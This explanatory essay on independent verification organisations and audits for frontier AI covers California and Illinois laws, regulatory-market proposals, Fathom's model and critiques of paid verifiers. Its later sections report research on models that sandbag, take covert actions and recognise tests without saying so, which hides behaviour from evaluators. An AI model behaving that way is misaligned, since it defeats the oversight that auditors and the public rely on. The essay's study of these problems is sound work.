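# Independent verification organisations for frontier AI: protected access, and whether verification should be mandatory

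## What an independent verification organisation is

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an outside body that a government designates or licenses to assess the risks and safeguards of AI systems. The arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which a company opens confidential records to a qualified outsider, who then publishes a conclusion that investors, customers and officials can rely on. Here the companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Check Before Launch*, a paper on vetting AI models from the think tank Third Way, describes the IVO as a "novel kind of private auditor" and presents it as an alternative to vetting by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body.

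In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on outside checks of frontier AI. California's SB 813 allows the state to designate verifiers but does not require developers to hire one, while Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. People usually describe the difference as voluntary versus mandatory, but those labels cover several separate decisions, which are easier to distinguish after seeing how developers check their own models.

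### How developers check their own models

The basic tool is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. As NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They may test whether it could help someone hack a company or build a bioweapon, or whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. The developer can respond to a dangerous ability by making the model refuse certain requests from the public, or to bad behaviour by disclosing it or postponing the release, and then tests the model again.

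Most large developers link these tests to a safety framework, a written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Their common elements include capability thresholds that would require new protections, security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it works), safeguards on public use, and conditions for halting a planned release.

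Developers make only weak commitments to outside evaluation. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI for independent ones "when available and feasible". Outside evaluators mostly test models through an external interface, so they see the model's answers but little of the company's internal systems. The company also decides how much time they get. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before its release, but gave it four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

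Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons why self-assessment is not enough. Developers cannot foresee every risk of their systems, and a cohesive team can dismiss its own doubts. They also have a conflict of interest, because they judge whether a model is safe enough to release while wanting to release it. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

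### What SB 53 requires

California's first law on the subject, SB 53, left this arrangement in place and made parts of it public. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, he then convened a working group of academics, which published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented it as a response to the report's recommendations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

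The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least yearly, and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

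Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
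- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A thief who copied a model's weights and had not yet hurt anyone would therefore not trigger a report under the first item.

The act also protects staff who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for giving the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own superiors evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

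Under the act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including one that breaks its own framework. As METR's summary of the state laws points out, this makes the commitments in a framework legally binding. But the provisions on outside assessment only require disclosure. A large developer must describe how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and with each new model it must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to hire any. The act also gives no one outside the company a routine right to inspect the models and records behind the published documents, so the state relies on what the developer reports and what employees or members of the public bring forward.

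### Who counts as independent

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish first-party assessors, who are the developer's own staff, from second-party assessors, who are contractors, and third-party assessors, who have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The industry uses "third-party" more loosely. Much of what companies call third-party testing happens under agreements whose terms the company largely dictates, which makes it closer to second-party work.

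Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its research, but NPR quotes METR's disclosure that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it reason to keep relations "cordial". An evaluator that relies on a company for future access could lose it by publishing an unwelcome result.

An IVO that a developer picks and pays would also count as second-party under the strict definition. Government designation is meant to compensate for this, because a body that can lose its status has a reason to be honest that does not depend on the client. How well this works depends on whether the government ever withdraws the status. Brundage and colleagues accept paid private auditors but also want public disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

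### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation produces a measurement. An audit produces a conclusion about a company's conduct or claims, judged against a stated standard, and it can be no better than that standard. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, to include the study of companies as well as models.)

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for third-party validation of its risk models, meaning its account of how harm could come about. In that framework, the company wrote that, where appropriate, it "may engage relevant and appropriate external actors". An auditor checking whether the company kept to that sentence would have to pass it whether it had consulted twenty outside experts or none. The audit report would be accurate, but a reader would learn nothing from it about whether the company had understood the risks.

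Checking compliance is still useful. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having an outsider assess whether a company follows its own framework, since staff and the public may not currently trust that it does. California considered a similar requirement. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required large developers to retain an auditor every year from 2030 to report on whether they had "substantially complied" with their own safety protocols, but the legislature removed the clause before passage. Even with that clause, a developer with a weak protocol could have received a clean report each year by following it.

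ARI (2026) proposes federal rules under which government examiners would separately confirm that a developer follows its framework and that the framework is adequate. Adequacy is much harder to judge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An outside verifier has the same imperfect tools as the developer, but it can bring different incentives and might add some tests the developer had not thought of.

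### The case in the California Report

The June 2025 report is the closest thing California has to an official argument for outside assessment, though Bommasani and colleagues state that they argue neither for nor against any particular bill. Their motto is "trust but verify". They begin by noting that developers disclose little. In a 2024 transparency index, 14 major developers averaged 34% on training data, 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on the effects of models once in use. In their view, more disclosure would help, but developers can disclose only what they know, and developers themselves do not fully understand the technology.

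The report argues that a company with private knowledge of a risk and a product to sell should not be the only source of evidence about that risk, and it gives two historical examples. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements stressing doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The report states that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

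They credit third-party assessment with three strengths: scale, because thousands of people are willing to probe these models; a wider range of backgrounds and disciplines than any company's staff; and independence. They also argue that developers would benefit, since verified safety practices could reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, and rivals would have to compete on safety publicly. They favour a legal "safe harbour" for researchers, because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and those who do it risk bans or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in an open letter in March 2024.

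Only part of this supports an IVO. A large, open crowd of researchers testing public models has scale and diversity, but a handful of designated organisations with confidential access would have neither. The argument from independence still applies, to the extent that the verifier is independent. The tobacco example is more useful than the report suggests, because it supports access to records more strongly than it supports more outside opinion. Independent scientists had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the companies drowned it out. Outsiders lacked the companies' internal files, which became public through litigation that ended in a settlement in 1998. The report's further claim that independent assessment could have changed the outcome in energy policy is plausible but still conjecture. None of the report's main historical cases involves a private verifier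 with a right to see confidential material.

Some direct evidence comes from AI. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing in which the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found safety issues that the developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, so the example shows that outsiders can find safety issues, but not whether private organisations hired by the developer would do as well.

### Protected access

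A verifier needs protected access, meaning access to plans, models, staff and incident records that law or contract secures, that stays confidential, and that the developer cannot withdraw because it dislikes a finding. "Protected access" is a descriptive phrase, not a term in the enacted text of SB 813 or an established one in the research literature, which uses similar phrases. Brundage and colleagues write of "deep, secure access" to non-public information, and RUSI, a British defence and security institute, titled a 2026 publication *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Both phrases emphasise security. "Protected" is meant to cover the verifier's position as well, when it finds something the company would rather not publish.

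### Five choices behind "mandatory or voluntary"

A law on verification has to settle at least five things, and it can be strict on one and lax on the next.

1. Whether a developer must hire a verifier at all.
2. Whether it must open its records. A duty to hire does not settle this, because a company could retain an auditor and then show it only a tidy selection of documents.
3. Who sets the standard. It could be the developer, through its own framework, or the verifier, an industry body or the state.
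4. Who selects and pays the verifier. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on ways of paying that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.
5. What follows a bad finding. The answer might be nothing, or publication, a fine, the loss of some advantage in court, or a bar on releasing the model. ARI would let private verifiers assist but reserve every binding consequence for the government.

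Most people would call SB 53 voluntary on verification, because it does not require developers to hire a verifier. It therefore has no rules on who selects or pays one. Developers must send certain reports to the state, but need not open their records to an outside assessor. They write their own standard, but a large developer that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

A law could also compel every developer to hire a verifier and still achieve little if the developer chose the verifier, wrote the standard and decided which files to hand over. Even without a legal requirement, a developer might find an audit very hard to refuse if insurers or government buyers insisted on one, as Brundage and colleagues hope they will. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if audits remain optional in practice, careful companies would bear the costs and the public would remain exposed to the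 developers that stayed out.

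## The original proposal: licensed private verifiers that developers choose to hire

The IVO comes from a proposal that would have required every AI developer to hire a private regulator of its choice. Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, set out the general model in a 2017 book on law in a global economy. She then applied it to AI with Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when their first version circulated in December 2019 and is now at Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gave a fuller account, which they updated for a law journal in 2026. Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs, turned the model into the IVO and made hiring one optional.

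### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark start from two shortcomings in how governments handle AI. The first is a technical deficit, because officials lack the knowledge to turn a goal such as "safe" into technical requirements. The second is a democratic deficit. Western governments have mostly left the details to industry standards bodies, so engineers who work for the regulated companies end up making choices about values. This hardly mattered for riverboat boilers in the nineteenth century, because everyone agreed that they should not explode, but people disagree about what makes a hiring system biased. The standards bodies have also supplied little detail. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a company sets its own objectives for things like fairness and documents how it pursues them.

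The original proposal is a market in which private regulators compete for clients. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators that have shown they can deliver that outcome, and requires every company in the field to hire one of them. Companies can compare regulators and switch. Each regulator chooses its own methods. In the car example, it might demand the vehicles' data and use machine learning to spot risky driving. The government then checks the results, for instance by measuring how much each regulator's clients contribute to excess accidents, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

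The proposal aims to draw money and engineers into inventing better ways to regulate. Hadfield and Clark think a public agency would not take the financial risks that such work needs, even if it could hire the right people. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to form a start-up that sold regulation to AI companies.

In this scheme, competition lowers the price of regulation without changing its quality, because a regulator that fails to achieve the outcome the government requires loses its licence. Most of the later dispute is about whether a government can maintain quality this way.

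Judging verifiers by outcomes is easiest where failures are common enough to count. Hadfield and Clark's worked example for frontier AI, the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, is much harder. The government would set a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would judge applicants for the licence by whether their testing "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help non-state groups produce dangerous toxins, and would work out what "high confidence" means as they went along. Because nobody can wait and count the attacks, the "outcome" is an expert opinion about the quality of some tests, so the licensing body needs to be nearly as skilled as the companies it licenses. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts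 under their model.

Hadfield and Clark also accept that a market needs enough customers. If only two or three companies develop a kind of AI, they cannot support several regulators that each have multiple clients and fear losing them. Frontier AI is close to that position. METR's comparison of safety frameworks covers twelve companies. If five verifiers shared twelve developers evenly, and every developer paid the same, a verifier that lost one client would lose about two-fifths of its income. Hadfield and Clark hope that the market would be larger if many countries licensed the same regulators. This would help less for frontier models than it might elsewhere, because the same few developers sell in most of those countries.

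### Fathom's version

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* appeared while Congress was debating a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Fathom offered the model as a way out of the choice between a single federal regime and a patchwork of state ones. It works in five steps:

1. A state or federal government sets outcomes, meaning safety goals and acceptable levels of risk. In April 2026 Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, gave biological risk, child safety, self-harm and autonomous replication (a model copying itself without human control) as possible subjects.
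2. The government licenses several competing IVOs. Each applies with a plan to show that its methods are independent, credible and adequate to the risk it wants to verify.
3. Developers decide whether to seek verification.
4. The IVO designs and runs the tests. If the developer has met the outcomes, the IVO certifies it, and the developer can display what Fathom calls a "gold standard" seal.
5. The government can withdraw the licence of an IVO that does its job badly.

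The accounts differ on when a verifier should lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark tie the licence to results among the licensed regulator's clients. Hadfield and Freedman tie it to the verifier's own conduct and methods, and would act on a misleading plan, compromised independence, or methods that technology has made obsolete. The second approach is more useful for rare disasters, because a government can check for obsolete methods at any time, whereas waiting for bad results could mean waiting until a certified model has contributed to mass deaths.

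### Why a developer would join

The inducement with the most legal force is liability protection. Hadfield and Freedman cite an Ohio bill that would give developers that submit to a licensed IVO a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. Someone who sues a company for negligence already has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. The presumption makes this harder because the court starts by assuming that the developer was careful, and the claimant must produce evidence to the contrary. Much of that evidence would be in the files of the developer and its verifier.

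Such protection is worth most to a company that expects lawsuits. People already sue AI developers over chatbots and self-harm, so the offer might well attract makers of consumer products. It should matter less for catastrophes, where the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, because a company cannot lose more than that. The protection also has a drawback for the public. If an IVO was lax, people harmed by a product it certified would find it harder to win in court.

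Fathom also expects buyers to prefer AI that carries the seal. Its precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified products such as smoke alarms. Governments and large firms could refuse to buy AI that no IVO had verified. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, thinks companies that run critical processes on AI might demand audits even without a mandate, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

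Lower insurance premiums are the remaining incentive. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers struggle to cover frontier AI because they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. IVO reports could supply one, and verified developers could then pay lower premiums. However, Hadfield and Freedman note that insurers need clear liability rules before they can price the risk, and only governments can make those rules. This incentive also overlaps with liability protection, since an insurer can charge a verified developer less if that developer is less likely to lose in court.

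### Who can punish a developer

Fathom's voluntary version dropped the earlier design's requirement that companies hire a regulator, and the regulator's power to punish them. A Fathom IVO can only refuse or withdraw its certificate. Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments authorise private regulators to fine their clients and impose requirements on them. In their first version, regulators could also revoke a company's licence to operate, and companies "would not have the option of remaining unregulated".

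Keller Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* singles out this omission. Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate at RAND, notes that Fathom's verifiers can impose no meaningful penalty without cutting off their own revenue. He is right about the incentive, but adding fines to a voluntary scheme would not fix it, because a developer that disliked a fine could leave. Even under Hadfield and Clark's mandatory scheme, a developer could pay its fine and move to a more lenient regulator the following year, unless the government had noticed the leniency and acted on it.

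Fathom has since moved part of the way back towards mandatory verification. In June 2026, its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* said participation should not be optional where the stakes are catastrophic, which for Fathom includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and AI that improves itself. For harms to person and property, Fathom still prefers a voluntary system with incentives. In August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside companies, Freedman and Hadfield wrote that AI needs a system that "requires and rewards independent evaluation".

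A federal draft bill that Fathom welcomed would restore the power to punish, but place it outside the IVO. The IVO would notify attorneys general when a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, and they could ask a court to stop it or to impose penalties. The verifier would not have to fine its own customer, but it would have to report that customer to a prosecutor, and might be just as likely to lose the contract as a result.

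### Facts and politics

Freedman argued for this approach in the publication Transformer, which also ran Scholl's reply. He wrote, in phrases Scholl quotes, that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and independent experts would find out how much risk a model carries.

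A 2026 dispute shows the appeal of this. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, cites a public standoff between Anthropic and the US government over whether one product was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic denied that the technique in question was dangerous, said that rival models could do the same, and complained that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Tests could establish whether rival models can do the same, but no neutral body had the job of running them.

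Scholl calls the hope of insulation from politics fanciful. Vaccines are safe, he writes, and the facts have not protected them from politics. The example shows that good evidence does not end a political fight, but agreed measurements may still narrow it. A more awkward problem is that, in the Anthropic dispute, Anthropic would have paid the IVO and the government could have shut it down, so each side would have had grounds to suspect it.

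Testing itself also mixes fact with choice. Hadfield and Clark make this point against industry standards bodies, whose statistical measures of bias they regard as controversial answers to a question about values. An IVO makes a similar choice when it decides how hard to attack a model before declaring it safe. Freedman's separation works well for narrow questions, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, but much less well for the broad judgement behind a certificate.

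### Whether verifiers would sell leniency

Scholl's main objection is that developers choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that does more than the government's minimum takes longer and costs more, but its client gets no better certificate. He therefore expects IVOs to do only the minimum and compete on speed and price.

Hadfield and Clark want verifiers to compete on price too, and they rely on the licence to maintain quality. The objection has force because officials probably cannot judge quality well yet. If they could, a verifier that did the minimum would be doing what the public had asked of it. But even evaluators struggle to say what their results mean outside test conditions. A government that cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a hasty one will let the hasty verifier keep its licence, and that verifier will win the clients.

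Customers could correct this if they wanted strict verifiers. Scholl points out that people who buy a building usually want strict fire codes because they do not want it to burn down. But much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the buyer, so some buyers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier and take the leniency as a sign that the developer concentrates on features.

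One remedy would be to assign verifiers to developers at random, a method that researchers have tried with auditors in other industries. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation in testing. That seems too strong, because verifiers could still compete for licences, and a government could send more work to those that found problems others had missed. But random assignment would weaken competition on price, so somebody other than the developer might have to set the fees.

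### The credit rating comparison

Scholl's best example is the credit rating agencies, private companies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst at one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Whole classes of these securities later fell from AAA to junk almost overnight.

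Clark and Hadfield examined this failure in their first version of the model and traced the bad incentive to its source. John Moody introduced his grades for railroad bonds in 1909, and in the early decades investors paid for ratings, so an agency had reason to be accurate. In the 1930s governments began to write the ratings into law, for instance by barring banks from buying bonds with low grades. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a short list of recognised agencies. During the same decade the agencies switched to charging bond issuers. An issuer now needed a good grade to sell to regulated buyers, and it paid the agency that awarded the grade.

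An IVO market would reproduce much of this. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and would gain a legal advantage from a favourable finding. Punishment for careless verification would also come late. According to Scholl, penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened an agency's survival, while turning business away would have reduced its market share immediately. An AI verifier could likewise certify carelessly for years before a rare disaster exposed it. Reputation may offer little protection in the meantime. Clark and Hadfield cite research which found that S&P, after errors had damaged its reputation, recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

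The comparison is weaker on government oversight. Scholl writes that the government certified the rating agencies just as it would certify IVOs, but the SEC recognised the agencies in 1973 without directly supervising them. The SEC shielded them from lawsuits over the accuracy of their ratings, and courts accepted their argument that ratings were opinions and therefore free speech. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, whereas an IVO's licence would depend on its verification methods. The rating agencies' failure without such supervision therefore does not prove that a supervised market of IVOs must fail.

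The history of credit rating agencies suggests how supervision could decay. After 2008, Congress created an office to review the agencies every year. Its public reports do not name agencies that broke the rules, and it cannot bring cases itself. Financial rules had come to depend so heavily on ratings that nobody believed the government would remove a major agency from its list of recognised agencies. Scholl finds the same reluctance in accounting, where officials have avoided destroying large firms because so few would remain; the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. An IVO market with a dozen possible clients might have only three or four verifiers. Closing one would leave several developers without a verifier, and they would all have reason to lobby against the closure.

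Governments can also neglect their oversight work. Clark and Hadfield give the example of the US aviation regulator, which let manufacturers' employees certify much of their own companies' work before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. A 2015 inquiry found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 such employees and had reviewed the work of nine in a year.

In some respects an AI verifier would be harder to supervise than a rating agency. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so anyone can compare old ratings with what happened. An IVO's certificates would be harder to check this way, because most models certified as unlikely to cause a catastrophe will cause none, whether or not they deserved the certificate. A reader commenting on Scholl's essay also pointed out that rating agencies could read all the loan data, whereas an IVO can inspect only part of a model.

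The small number of frontier models would make it easier for a government to check an IVO's work by repeating a sample of its tests on the same models and comparing the results. Clark and Hadfield's more hopeful precedent, an international programme for medical devices, uses a related check. Regulators from five countries accept reports from private auditors and send observers to some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say how well the programme worked. Its auditors also have thousands of potential customers, so no single manufacturer has much influence over them.

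### Fathom's answers and its part in SB 813

Fathom's June 2026 position meets some of Scholl's objections. Fathom wants IVOs to examine models with their own tools instead of confirming that a developer does what it claims. It criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors, and it prefers licensed evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Those rules would need to be strong, because a developer that picks its verifier from a licensed list can still pick the most lenient one. Anthropic's proposals, which Fathom describes with approval, address this problem more directly with pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

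Fathom also concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification, and it leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. For the gravest risks, then, it is no longer firmly committed to the competition that Scholl criticises. But making verification mandatory does not by itself answer his objection. Credit rating agencies did their damage in a market where the law had already made ratings necessary, and issuers looked for an agency that would give them a good one.

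Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including the frontier labs that IVOs would verify. In that statement, Fathom doesn't say whether any of these philanthropists made their money in AI.

Fathom took the voluntary model to California as the sponsor of SB 813, a bill carried by Senator Jerry McNerney. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it alongside the legislator. The text of SB 813 changed between drafts. Freedman said in press coverage on the California State Senate's *In The News* page that other states could take up McNerney's voluntary review panels, creating a policy "that can be national, even if it’s not federal".

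## What a verifier would need to see

What a verifier can conclude depends on what the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues built their January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, around this point. The paper accompanied the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded to press for independent audits of the top AI companies (Kahn, 2026: *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that might carry out or promote such audits, including METR, Fathom and Apollo Research. Most of what the paper describes is still a design, and when it was written, auditors had tried only the lowest of its four levels.

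### The AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how far a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company. It is not a safety grade. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it permits | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
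| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model through an external interface, with reasoning text visible and safety filters off; written statements; a few interviews | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any concealment |
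| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key models; samples of logs and training data; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
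| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; live monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

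AAL-1 can catch mistakes and AAL-2 can also catch negligence, but both depend on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to rule out deception. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make them ready in early and late 2027 respectively. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so a company determined to hide something could pass an audit at either of the levels they currently recommend.

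AAL-4 comes from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

They describe their cost figures as very uncertain. Even so, $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for a "large" developer under California's SB 53. At that scale, concern for secrecy would explain a refusal to grant deep access better than cost would. If a company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the missing evidence against it instead of leaving it out of the report. They take this practice, called drawing an adverse inference, from financial auditing.

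### Safety plans and internal risk assessments

Suppose a developer announces that a new model is "below our danger threshold" for biological weapons. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes three questions for such a claim: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and does the test support the claim? To answer them properly, a verifier would need access to the company's plans, models, staff and incident logs.

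The plans and risk assessments show what the claim means. A published safety framework might state the threshold in one sentence, for instance that the model must not give substantial help to a novice. The internal documents should show which test the company used to measure "substantial help", what score counted as passing, and when the company chose that score. Brundage and colleagues favour pre-registration, the scientific practice of writing down questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Dated drafts would let a verifier check whether the company changed the pass mark after seeing the scores.

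The fullest version of such a document is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. At AAL-2, the auditor checks most or all parts of the safety case and repeats a sample of the company's tests. Someone who saw only the published summary could not tell whether the company had run ten tests and reported only the best six.

Sharing these papers is risky for the developer. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could be useful to a weapon-maker, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold such details for that reason. A memo in which staff discuss a danger could also become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies therefore want to protect legally privileged material, meaning confidential communications with their lawyers. Protecting legal advice is reasonable, but it could tempt a company to route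 its most awkward risk assessments through the legal department.

### Models

Most outside evaluators get only an external interface to the model, which researchers call black-box access. In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum, on the grounds that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives results that are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since the necessary minimum may not be enough. But the claim that results will be faithful is less credible now, because it assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in practice.

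For the biological weapons claim, the verifier first needs a version of the model without its safeguards. If the public version refuses to discuss toxins, the verifier learns that the refusals work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Some abilities appear only after further training, so the verifier would also need permission to train the model.

A verifier can use a model's reasoning records, the text it writes while working towards an answer, to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. A model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, would look safe from outside. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, reports an experiment on a related problem, in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, something an ordinary interface would not allow. The model took fewer covert actions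 when its reasoning mentioned a test. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reasoning records are not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview by reading the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unwritten awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5% and written awareness at 0.8%. An outside evaluator with only the reasoning text would have missed most of the awareness.

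Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get every kind of access that a developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for the frontier labs and would benefit from such a rule, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic's own work, so they are harder to dismiss as an evaluator's sales pitch.

A verifier also has to know which model it is testing. Developers keep many versions, and those used only by their own staff may be more capable or less restricted than the public product. A model can also become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can accurately assess one well-behaved product and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. To check the biological weapons claim, the verifier would have to confirm that the version it tested is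 the one the company released, and ask whether employees already use a stronger one.

The model's weights are the most sensitive thing a developer could share, since anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. But a verifier can work with the weights on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. Secrets that a verifier can remember, such as how the developer designed or trained the model, are harder to protect.

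### Staff interviews

Interviews show how decisions were made. Suppose the biology testers had planned three weeks of work but stopped after one because the launch date had arrived. The results table would look the same as if they had stopped because the model could do nothing dangerous. A verifier who talked to the testers could find out whether they ran out of time, whether anyone objected to the conclusion and, if so, who overruled the objection.

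Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors use interviews to decide how far to trust the documents. An auditor needs to know who wrote a risk assessment and what that person stood to gain or lose from its conclusion. Several employees might also independently describe a habit of cutting corners that may not appear in any written policy.

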